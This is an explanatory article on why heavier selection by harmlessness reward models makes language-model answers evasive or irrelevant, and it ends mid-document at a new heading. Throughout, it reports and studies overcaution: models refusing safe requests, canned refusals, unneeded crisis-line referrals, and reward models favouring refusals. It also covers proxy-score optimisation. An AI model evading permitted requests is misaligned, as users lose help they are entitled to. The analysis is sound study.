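# Why stronger selection for harmlessness makes language model answers evasive or irrelevant

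## Background: choosing a model's answers by a harmlessness score

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant is a language model that developers have trained further to answer requests. Part of this training aims to prevent harm, such as helping someone plan a bank robbery or insulting the user. One common method scores each possible answer for harmlessness and favours the answers with high scores. This reduces harm, but an answer with no useful content can also score very high, and the more heavily developers rely on the score, the more of these answers reach users.

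### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. In practice, the program builds a response one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A different draw near the beginning can lead to a quite different answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, while higher values increase the chance of picking unlikely ones.

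Running the same prompt several times produces several candidate responses to choose from. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 and about 10 to 30 candidates per prompt as common settings for this kind of sampling.

### From comparisons to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for harmlessness, so developers collect judgements. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had paid workers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations the workers picked the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Such judgements are noisy, and the researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of the pairs, compared with the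 50% expected by chance. To save money, many later projects have another AI model make the comparisons.

A reward model turns the comparisons into a score. It is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a response together. (Older papers, Bai and colleagues' among them, call it a preference model.) The link between numbers and comparisons comes from a statistical model of paired contests, the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

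P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by one point, the probability is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. For each pair that a judge has compared, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the judge's choice and adjusts the reward model to raise it. It does this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response already leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so confident mistakes dominate the adjustment. After training on tens of thousands of pairs, the reward model can score responses that no judge has seen. If the judges compared responses for harmfulness, its output is a harmlessness score.

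A harmlessness score is meaningful only relative to the other candidates' scores, because adding the same constant to all of them changes none of the predicted preferences. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, even question whether a true numerical reward exists behind data that contain only comparisons. The score is also a prediction of what judges would prefer, so Huang and colleagues treat the reward model as an imperfect stand-in for a true quality that the developer cannot observe.

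### Two ways of applying the score

The simpler way is best-of-N. The program draws N candidate answers to a prompt, has the reward model score each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all wouldn't change the choice. Bai and colleagues mostly used N = 16 and called the procedure rejection sampling, a name also used in several papers of that period. Lambert reserves that name for a variant in which developers then train the model on the winning candidates, while best-of-N itself doesn't change the model. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often run methods related to best-of-N.

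*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) points out that each further candidate takes as much computation to generate as the last but adds less to the expected score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give a limit on the benefit in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. When the reward model compares the best of N candidates with one fresh answer from the same language model, and a tie counts as half a win, the best candidate wins at most N/(N + 1) of the time. That limit is 80% for four candidates and 94% for sixteen, and going to sixty-four raises it by only about four points.

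Reinforcement learning, the other way, changes the model itself. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a training algorithm shifts the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Bai and colleagues ran this loop over some 500,000 prompts, most of which a language model had written. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

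total reward = score − β × distance from the original model.

In theory, the best possible outcome of such training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one response scores two points higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises about sevenfold with β = 1 and about 55-fold with β = 0.5. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001. The distance between their trained and original models typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point, and they thought it might be unnecessary. With β this small, the theoretical optimum would put almost all probability on the top-scoring response, so how far their model moved presumably depended more on the length of training than on the penalty.

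The whole sequence of comparisons, reward model and training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it made the first ChatGPT possible. Lambert now describes it as one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of good examples and training on tasks with checkable answers. Best-of-N is also still widely used, and researchers like it because its mathematics is simple. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares the two methods as alternative ways to raise scores from the same reward model. A larger N, more training and a heavier weight on the score all increase the selection pressure, which is how strongly the score determines the model's answers.

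### How far selection moves the output

We can compare selection pressures by how much they change the model's output. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses that the new process gives. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat.

For best-of-N the calculation is short. Rank every response that the model could give by score, and assign each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single draw lands anywhere on this scale with equal probability. The best of N draws lands at u with density N × u^(N−1), and this density is also the ratio of new to old probability. Its logarithm is log N + (N − 1) log u. For the best of N draws log u averages −1/N, which leaves

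distance = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With 16 candidates, that is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. Keeping only the top sixteenth of all possible responses would give 2.77 nats. Best-of-16 is slightly less strict because 16 draws sometimes include none of those responses.

| Candidates (N) | Share kept (1/N) | Highest possible win rate against one draw | Distance by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
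| 4 | 25% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 6.25% | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 98% | 3.17 |

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is an upper bound, although papers had quoted it as an exact equality for years. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. With many draws, the better output almost always appears, so its probability of being chosen rises from one half towards one and the distance approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The distance can never exceed that limit, but the formula keeps growing with N. The derivation above fails in this case because draws can have equal scores. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that equality holds if each response has its own score and the scores are spread continuously, with no gaps and no concentration on a single value.

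The formula is nearly exact for real models when the same response hardly ever appears twice among the N candidates. Long free-form answers easily meet this condition, but a model may repeat a stock refusal word for word, so it is safer to treat 1.84 nats as an upper bound for the replies discussed here.

Best-of-N stays fairly close to the original model because the distance grows only with the logarithm of N. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need around 60,000 candidates to reach that distance. The post also cautions that nats are not equivalent across the two methods, since at small distances best-of-N raises the score more per nat than reinforcement learning does. Under both methods, each additional nat tends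 to add less to the score. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training the score rose roughly with the square root of the distance, so doubling the gain took four times the distance. Mroueh shows that no method can beat a square-root law of this kind, provided that extreme scores are about as rare under the original model as in a bell curve.

### Correlation and the comparison with hiring

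Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising line. At −1, they lie exactly on a falling line, and at 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one quantity from the other. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line accounts for, so at a correlation of 0.3 the line accounts for 9% of the variation.

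Personnel psychologists judge a hiring test by its validity, which is its correlation with the criterion, the outcome the employer wants. This is usually job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives average validities from many studies: 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.31 for tests of general mental ability and 0.07 for years of experience. Even structured interviews account for less than a fifth of the variation in performance, so an applicant can do well in the interview and still perform poorly at work.

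Best-of-N has the same structure, with the candidate answers as the applicants, the harmlessness score as the test, and being both safe and responsive to the question as job performance. Best-of-16 has a selection ratio of 1/16, like an employer with sixteen applicants for one post. A flawed test does little damage when the ratio is close to one, because nearly everyone is hired, but when the ratio is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on the test, including its errors.

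The comparison with hiring fits reinforcement learning less well than best-of-N. Hiring picks among existing applicants, and best-of-N picks among answers the model has already produced. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, repeatedly training it toward one score, so behaviour that used to be rare can become normal. Findings about personnel selection therefore apply fairly directly to best-of-N, but to reinforcement learning only as a guide to the direction of the effect.

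Even best-of-N differs from hiring. An employer eventually sees how a recruit performs, but an assistant's developer rarely learns whether a given answer was good. Best-of-N also compares only responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one among those responses. A score could separate innocent conversations from dangerous ones almost perfectly and still be poor at ranking sixteen replies to one question.

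### A sensitive question with a good answer

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. The subject is sensitive, but a good answer could prevent an accident. Suppose also that 30% of the model's sampled replies are harmful and read like instructions for making the gas. Another 65% are careful and relevant, naming the products to keep apart and explaining what to do if someone has already mixed them. The remaining 5% are evasive, meaning that they avoid the request, for instance by saying that the model can't discuss chemicals and suggesting that the user consult a professional.

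The percentages are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Only the careful replies, 65% of the total, meet the criterion, since the harmful replies are unsafe and the evasive ones don't inform the user. With a single draw, the user gets the three kinds in these proportions. With more candidates, the outcome depends on how the harmlessness score ranks the three kinds, and above all on whether evasive replies score higher than careful ones.

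## What counts as an evasive or irrelevant answer

A reply addresses a request if it gives the user as much of what they asked for as is safe. If nothing useful is safe to give, a reply can still address the request by explaining why the information is withheld or by offering a safe way to meet the same need. An evasive answer does none of these things. It is also irrelevant if its content doesn't concern the request at all. Most refusals are not irrelevant in this sense, because even "I can't help with that" responds to the request.

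A model isn't being evasive when it honestly says it cannot answer, so the same words can be reasonable under one prompt and evasive under another. "I don't have that information" is a good reply to a question about the user's own bank balance, but it is evasive as a reply to the question about household cleaners, which the model can answer. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) classifies refusals in training data mainly by whether the task is one the model cannot do or one it should not do.

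### Evasion in political interviews

Political scientists classified evasive replies long before chat assistants existed. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, cite earlier findings that politicians replied explicitly to 39–46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70–89% for other people. They ran a competition for programs that detect evasion in interviews with US presidents. The classification scheme had three levels of clarity and nine finer labels. One entry, *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), briefly defines the labels. A general reply lacks the detail the question called for, a deflection starts on topic and then makes a different point, and dodging ignores the question.

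This scheme classifies open refusals, admissions of ignorance and requests for clarification as *clear* non-replies. It classifies general replies, deflections and dodges as *ambivalent*, because they leave the listener unsure whether the question was answered. The scheme also works outside American politics. *PolERo* (2026) applied it to Romanian, although a linguist first had to adapt the definitions and settle the boundary cases.

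Some classifications also cover motive. In *Did they answer?* (2021), a study of US congressional hearings, annotators judged whether a witness had answered and whether the reply seemed honest. A language model's motives are harder to infer than a witness's, so it is safer to define evasion by the answer the user receives.

### Six kinds of evasive answer

Language models evade questions in some of the ways politicians do, and in a few ways politicians don't. The following examples, one of each kind, all reply to the question of which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed.

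| Kind | Example reply | Off-topic in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "No, I won't tell you that." | No |
| Canned text | "I can't answer that. Can I help you with anything else?" | No |
| Stock advice to seek help | "If you're feeling overwhelmed, please call a crisis line." | Yes, for this question |
| Reply too general to use | "Some household products can be dangerous, so handle them with care." | No |
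| Change of subject | "Let's talk about something more cheerful. Any plans for the weekend?" | Yes |
| Incoherent text | "The mixed of cleaners is gas cleaner household which." | Yes, for lack of any content |

Canned text, unlike a flat refusal, is the same whatever the user asks. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) call it a template refusal in *ALTSTEER*, meaning a short, fixed reply with little or no explanation. They found their templates by reading the most frequent refusals of one model, Llama 3.1.

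Incoherent text is on the list because a harm classifier, a program that labels responses as harmful or harmless, can pass it as safe. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a response to a dangerous prompt as harmful only if it contains something that is at once unsafe, relevant and useful. By this definition, telling a would-be bomb maker to fill a bottle with water is harmless. The definition makes sense for deciding whether an attack on a model succeeded, but it gives the same "harmless" label to careful refusals, gibberish, replies about something else, repetitions of the prompt and a bare "Sure, happy to help". Yang and colleagues saw both incoherent and repetitive replies in real attacks.

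### Replies that only look evasive

If another user asks how to fill a neighbour's flat with the gas, no safe answer exists, so a refusal that gives its reason isn't evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that would still refuse unethical requests, but would always engage with them and explain its objection. Kwon and colleagues likewise contrast a simple refusal of one sentence with an explained refusal, which adds why the request is unsafe and suggests one safe alternative.

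A partial answer leaves out only the dangerous part. For the original question about cleaners, it might name the products to keep apart and describe the symptoms of exposure, but give no quantities. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) studies prompts like this one, which can serve innocent or harmful ends, and sorts the replies into four modes: a refusal, a high-level answer on the requested topic, a concrete answer to a safer version of the task, and a direct answer. A high-level answer can look much like a reply too general to use. The difference is whether someone with an innocent purpose learns what they needed to know. OpenAI now trains its models to give safe partial answers and redirections, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes.

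A refusal can offer to talk about something else, or it can supply a safe alternative. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the 77% of replies that didn't comply. The offer appeared in 55% of these refusals and a safe alternative in 39%, and some contained both. A model can add an offer to any refusal without giving the user anything, so an otherwise evasive answer that includes one is still evasive.

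In Li and colleagues' data, refusals without reasons also seem to be partly a problem of older models. Only 23% of the refusals gave no reason, while 70% appealed to ethics. Refusals without a reason predominated in just three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, all released earlier than most of the others. A refusal that gives a reason can still be evasive, though, since the reason may be a stock phrase about acting responsibly.

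### Hard cases

Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and they can't stop crying, and asks how to tell their children. Nothing in the message suggests danger. A reply that gives only a crisis line is on topic, because it concerns the user's distress, but it is evasive, however kind, because it doesn't address how to tell the children. Including the crisis line after an answer to the question would do no harm, and if the user had hinted at suicide, it should come first.

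In another case, nobody was upset. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports 28 replies in which OpenAI's o1-mini treated a philosophical puzzle about whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley as a real crisis, and referred the user to mental health services. These replies are off-topic in the strict sense. Li and colleagues describe a third case, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused to explain how to paralyse someone with a knife, then urged the user to see a mental health professional. The refusal was justified and the advice didn't replace an answer, so the reply as a whole isn't evasive, but Li and colleagues worry that such advice treats the user as ill and may provoke them.

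An unasked-for safety lecture can be true and still evasive. "Always store household chemicals out of children's reach" is sound advice, but on its own it doesn't tell the user which products to keep apart. If a complete answer follows, the same sentence is only padding. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a full answer with a disclaimer or an ethical remark a "partial refusal". Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, use that term for replies that both refuse and answer, so partial-refusal rates from the two works aren't comparable. In an example of padding from *Constitutional AI*, a model asked whether white people are superior flatly rejected the idea, then added the canned line "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

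Finally, a refusal may restate the request, as in "I can't tell you which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed." This is on topic, but it is as evasive as a flat refusal because it gives the user neither information nor a reason for refusing. "I can't tell you how to gas your neighbour" is strictly speaking evasive too, since it also gives no reason, but the reason is so obvious that the user loses little.

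### Detecting refusals

Refusals are the easiest kind of evasion to count. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to count them: search for stock phrases, use a classifier trained on labelled examples, or have a general language model judge the answers.

Phrase search takes little computation, but it flags some helpful replies as refusals and misses some real refusals. Röttger and colleagues flagged every reply that began with "I'm sorry", "as an AI", "I cannot" or similar words. This flagged GPT-4's good advice on disposing of a dead hamster because the reply opened with condolences. On 200 unsafe prompts, human annotators counted 36% of one Mistral model's replies as full or partial refusals, while phrase search found 7.5%. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a set of phrase patterns matched the majority label of human annotators 80% of the time and flagged too many replies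 as refusals overall.

Punctuation alone can cause a pattern to miss a refusal. OpenAI's o3 writes "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which a pattern with a straight one doesn't match. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) had the same problem. Its detector also treats any reply shorter than 50 characters as a refusal, so it would misclassify "Never mix bleach with ammonia or acids", a correct and useful answer to the question about cleaners.

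Better patterns can fix many of these errors, but a list of refusal phrases can't catch an evasive reply that contains none of them. Both the vague warning and the small talk about the weekend would be counted as answers. A falling refusal rate may therefore mean that a model has become more helpful, or only that it now evades questions without using the listed phrases.

### Safe prompts that sound dangerous

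Counting refusals measures over-refusal only if the prompts deserved an answer. Röttger and colleagues therefore wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 22%.

These questions became too easy for later models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the method in *OR-Bench* to produce 80,000 prompts. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded dangerous, and three other models voted on whether each result was safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass such a vote could still be harmful, so a few of the refusals counted as errors may be correct.

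The scoring rules have a larger gap. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant it is. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) reproduces the instructions for OR-Bench's model judge, which contain nearly the same rule. A reply about cleaners that is too general to be useful could therefore count as full compliance. Cui and colleagues report that phrase search came within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's judgements for the two models they compared. This supports using phrase search to detect refusals, but it doesn't show that either method detects vague answers, since neither checks for them.

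The wording of the judge's instructions can change the result considerably. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), the judge flags only explicit refusals, so a rambling digression passes as an attempt to answer. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), the judge decides whether the response answers the question. This should catch irrelevant replies such as small talk about the weekend, but it also counts good redirections as not answering. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to download a television series illegally and the model suggests subscribing to Netflix.

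### Text similarity

Another approach is to measure relevance directly. A language model can compare two texts and output a number for how closely related they are. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the similarity between prompt and response as its measure of relevance, and stock refusals score low on it. The measure should also catch changes of subject, which phrase search misses.

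However, a reply's similarity to the question doesn't show whether the reply is useful. A justified refusal tends to score lower than a detailed harmful answer because it contains less of what the user asked about. A refusal that names the request scores higher because of the shared words, and a reply that repeats the question may score highest.

Yang and colleagues' tests show how large this error can be. For each harmful prompt, they took four harmful answers and checked whether a measure rated all of them above various useless replies. One measure, which used the language model BERT to compute similarity to a reference answer, scored 0.996 out of 1 when the useless replies were about something else, but only 0.033 when they repeated the prompt. A measure of similarity to the prompt itself would presumably give repetition even higher ratings.

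### Human and model judges

People are good at recognising refusals. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed on 94% to 98% of replies, depending on the model. Model judges come close when the question is only whether a reply complied. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 matched the human verdict on that question in 95% of cases, but in only 83% on whether a refusal supplied a real alternative. The second label records only that an alternative was present, not whether it was any good.

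Kwon and colleagues also account for safety by multiplying the share of replies that contain an alternative by the share of those alternatives that leak nothing harmful. If 80% of replies contain an alternative and a tenth of those leak, the rate of safe alternatives is 72%. Unlike a refusal count, this measure gives credit for redirection, but it still relies on a model to judge what counts as an alternative.

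Model judges can also count a reply as an answer when it only promises one. Yang and colleagues tested replies that began with something like "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" and then stopped. One judge gave these replies an average harmfulness score of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though its instructions were to treat them as harmless.

Vague replies are hard for people to classify as well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Thomas and colleagues' annotators reached 0.97 when separating clear replies from clear non-replies, but only 0.43 when separating replies that were too general from replies that gave the information implicitly. The programs in the competition showed a similar pattern, with the best scoring 0.89 out of 1 on the three levels of clarity and 0.68 on the nine finer labels. A better program can't fully close that gap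 while people disagree about when a general answer is too general.

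## Why a harmlessness score rates evasive answers highly

Even a mediocre harmlessness score would probably rank the harmful replies about household cleaners last, as it should. Comparing a careful reply with an evasive one is harder. Neither is harmful, so a score for harmlessness alone gives the careful reply no advantage. The way developers have collected comparisons and defined harm often favors the evasive reply.

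### What the workers' comparisons recorded

Workers for Bai and colleagues picked the more harmful of two replies, which also identified the better one without losing any information. But "better" here meant only "less harmful". When a worker compares a careful reply about cleaners with a refusal and decides which could do more harm, only the careful reply contains any information about poisonous gas. The worker has no instruction to credit that reply for the accident it might prevent.

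If workers marked the careful reply as more harmful than the refusal in only 60% of such pairs, the Bradley-Terry model would score the refusal higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Even that small lead would be enough for best-of-N to choose the refusal over every careful candidate. The real data may have contained few pairs this close, because Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. If so, the reward model ranked careful replies and refusals by generalizing from clearer cases, where the reply that went along with the request was presumably the harmful one.

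The instruction also affected how the conversations developed. Whichever reply a worker picked became the next turn, and a typical conversation had about four comparisons, so the conversations tended to get worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues wanted this, because they were exploring how far people could push a model. But they concluded that, beyond the first turn, the data never showed what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. They had in mind a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it.

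*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that answering "I can't answer that" to prompts meant to provoke harm was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. To do this, a model only has to recognise a harmful request, which is easier to learn than giving a good answer. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, since a reply that already counts as the least harmful is hard to improve on. In early trials that asked workers to choose the *less* harmful reply, some found it confusing to provoke harm and reward its absence at the same time, and they often made mistakes.

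Bai and colleagues measured the resulting conflict by training reward models on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, and the share of harmlessness comparisons ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. On helpfulness pairs, the reward models trained only on harmlessness agreed with the workers far less often than the 50% expected by chance, which means that the less helpful reply usually got the higher score.

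The helpfulness pairs came from conversations in which people wanted ordinary help, so an unhelpful reply would have prevented little harm. The harmlessness-only models had apparently learned a general rule against complying with requests, which extended to innocent ones. The conflict ran in both directions, since reward models trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance on harmlessness.

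### Three ways to count as harmless

Bai and colleagues left the meaning of harm to the workers' intuition instead of giving them a written definition. But a written definition can also make evasive answers count as harmless. Yang and colleagues count text as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful. A reply with nothing unsafe in it is therefore harmless, but so is one that fails to answer the question because it is off topic or useless.

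Careful replies have a further disadvantage if the measure gives a probability of harm instead of a yes or no. The careful reply about cleaners is relevant and useful, so it already meets two of the three conditions, and its probability of harm depends on how likely the classifier rates it to be unsafe. Because the reply describes how a poisonous gas forms, the classifier will probably give that some probability. Small talk about the weekend fails all three conditions, so it should get a lower probability of harm, and a program that picks the least harmful candidate would choose it over the careful reply.

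In Yang and colleagues' test data, the "irrelevant" replies are harmful answers to *other* dangerous requests, which is an extreme case for the relevance condition. Under their definition, a working recipe for malware is a harmless reply to someone who asked how to build a bomb.

Many widely used classifiers don't apply the relevance condition. LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, which label text as safe or unsafe, often rated these irrelevant replies as no less harmful than the real harmful answers. Yang and colleagues suspect that the classifiers' training ignored relevance. ShieldGemma scored a perfect 1 for telling harmful answers from plain refusals, but only 0.16 for telling them from dangerous text about something else. Yang and colleagues count such ratings of irrelevant text as errors, though a developer choosing text for users might welcome them. A classifier that does apply the relevance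 condition should rate any off-topic reply as harmless, and either kind should rate small talk about the weekend as harmless because it is innocuous.

### SafeTune: measuring harm and relevance together

For SafeTune, d'Aloisio and colleagues measured relevance by how similar a reply was to its prompt, and harm with Yang and colleagues' classifier. They first gave 137 harmful prompts to four small language models and collected three replies to each. The share of harmful replies was 46.7% for Qwen3.5 0.8B, 29.2% for Gemma 3 1B, 5.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and 2.9% for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B. The last two models often just apologised and said they couldn't assist, and their replies were much less similar to the prompts.

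Across the 548 combinations of four models and 137 prompts, the Spearman correlation between harmfulness and similarity was 0.557. (A Spearman correlation compares the rank order of two quantities instead of their raw values.) Less harmful combinations thus tended to be less relevant, as one would expect if evasion were a common way of being harmless.

Part of this correlation may come from the classifier's instructions, though. They rule out calling a reply harmful unless it is relevant, so an off-topic reply should score low on both measures. Differences between the models could also produce much of the correlation. If one model refused every prompt and another complied with every prompt, their pooled replies would show a strong positive correlation, even though neither model's replies varied.

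The figure of 0.557 is weak evidence about best-of-N, which selects among one model's replies to a single prompt. The correlation among those replies could be quite different. In the invented example about cleaners, 30% of replies are harmful and relevant, 65% are harmless and relevant, and 5% are harmless and evasive. If the evasive replies count as irrelevant, the correlation between harmfulness and relevance is only 0.15.

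SafeTune searches for settings that make one model's replies both less harmful and more relevant. Each configuration consists of a temperature, four other text-generation settings and one of three short standing instructions, such as "You are a safe assistant." The program starts with 20 configurations and has the model answer the same prompt five times under each. It scores each configuration separately on the share of its replies that the classifier labels harmful and on their average similarity to the prompt. The program then recombines and randomly alters the better configurations, and repeats this for 15 generations.

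The search keeps the scores for harmlessness and relevance separate. It favours a configuration unless another one does at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. A configuration that makes the model refuse every time would get a perfect harmlessness score, but the search would stop favouring it after finding an equally harmless one with more relevant replies.

D'Aloisio and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5 0.8B with two prompts, one about building a fake banking site to steal friends' passwords and one about making bullets for a printed gun. Over ten runs per prompt, harm fell and similarity rose, both by a statistically large margin. In their example, the untuned model refused to help with the fake site but then outlined how to build a website, while the tuned model suggested constructive alternatives. So low harm and high relevance can go together, at least for this model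 and these prompts.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The search ran separately on each prompt, and the published scores are those of the configurations it selected. Each score is based on five replies. A configuration that produces a harmful reply 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of producing none in five, so a few of the roughly 300 configurations will look safer than they are.

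The setting that mattered most controls repetition, and the best configurations all made the model more likely to repeat itself. This calls for caution because repetition could improve both scores without improving the answer. Echoing the prompt raises the similarity score, and under the classifier's instructions, text that adds nothing to the prompt does not count as useful. D'Aloisio and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and leave a qualitative check of the replies to later work.

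### Reward models trained only on harmlessness

A more direct test is to check whether a reward model trained only for harmlessness scores an answer or a refusal higher. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, did this with 54 small reward models. They trained six GPT-2 and SmolLM2 language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, separately on the helpfulness half of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, the harmlessness half, and both. They ran each combination from three random starting points.

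The table shows how often the reward models of each single-objective type gave the highest score to the right reply, averaged over 18 models.

| Test | Right reply | Chance | Trained on harmlessness only | Trained on helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | The refusal | 50% | 98.7% | 11.5% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | The answer | 50% | 5.8% | 91.4% |
| AlpacaEval Easy | The stronger model's answer | 50% | 17.8% | 87.4% |
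| LLMBar Natural | The answer that follows the instruction | 50% | 44.4% | 61.4% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | The answer that follows the instruction | 50% | 74.3% | 23.5% |
| Focus | The on-topic answer among four | 25% | 37.3% | 20.6% |

The harmlessness-only reward models gave the refusal the higher score on about 94% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 98.7% of unsafe prompts. They were mostly detecting refusals, and whether the request was dangerous made little difference.

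Their scores also favored the weaker model on AlpacaEval Easy, a set of general instructions with one answer from GPT-4 Turbo and one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. GPT-4 Turbo's answer scored higher in only 17.8% of pairs. A bias toward short or vague text might explain this. Outright refusals probably can't, since both models were trying to follow the instructions.

In each harmlessness-only model, Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data and set their output to zero. The share of right choices fell from 98.7% to about 71% on unsafe prompts and rose from 5.8% to about 33% on safe ones. The bias toward refusals therefore weakened by about 27 points on both kinds of prompt, as one would expect if it depended little on whether the prompt was dangerous. But general damage to the models would also push both figures toward 50%, so the result isn't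 conclusive.

The language models were small, and GPT-2 was also very old. All the training data came from Bai and colleagues, so the results can't show whether harmlessness data collected differently would have the same effect. The results do agree with Bai and colleagues' finding on mixtures, which covered models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Refusals compared with off-topic answers

The last two rows of the table seem to contradict the rest. The harmlessness-only models recognised on-topic answers better than the helpfulness-only models did, which is surprising if a harmlessness score favours answers that avoid the question.

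The explanation depends on what these tests contain. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built the Focus tests in *RewardBench 2* by having a language model slightly alter real users' prompts. Each item combines one answer to the original prompt with three answers to altered versions. In their example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong replies discuss its effects on post-war diplomacy, its environmental damage and changes in American public opinion. All three are informative answers to related questions, and none refuses, gives a canned line or changes to a safer subject.

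Focus can't show whether a harmlessness score rewards evasion, because its prompts are general requests, and an answer to the wrong question about the atomic bomb is no safer than an answer to the right one. The result does suggest that the harmlessness-only models had no general bias toward irrelevant text. They were biased toward refusals, and perhaps toward less helpful text more broadly.

The 37.3% score is also low, since chance is 25% and most of the leading reward models in Malik and colleagues' comparison scored above 90%. The advantage over helpfulness-only models came mainly from the GPT-2 family. It reversed in SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model in the study, which scored 31% after harmlessness-only training and 42% after helpfulness-only training.

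The gap is wider on LLMBar Neighbor, one of four adversarial sets of instructions on which harmlessness-only models beat helpfulness-only ones. *RewardBench* (2024), an earlier collection of tests for reward models, says this material was designed specifically to fool language models that act as judges. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against deceptive answers. Another reading is that the test favours any model that gives low scores to answers that look helpful, whether or not it understands the instruction. The wrong answers look more helpful than the right ones, which is why helpfulness-only models scored as low as 23.5%.

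The other rows support this second reading. On AlpacaEval Easy, where the better answer also looks better, the harmlessness-only models were usually wrong. On LLMBar Natural, whose items aren't designed to mislead, they scored 44.4%, slightly below chance. If harmlessness training had improved how well the models understood instructions, they should have done better there too.

There is little direct evidence that harmlessness scores rate strictly off-topic answers highly. Some comes from the written definitions, under which any off-topic reply is harmless, and some from Bai and colleagues' early assistants, which recommended therapy at any sign of displeasure. None of the tests in the table compares a careful answer to a sensitive question with a reply about something else. The reward model has to make that comparison when one of the candidate answers to the question about cleaners is small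 talk.

### Changing the labels

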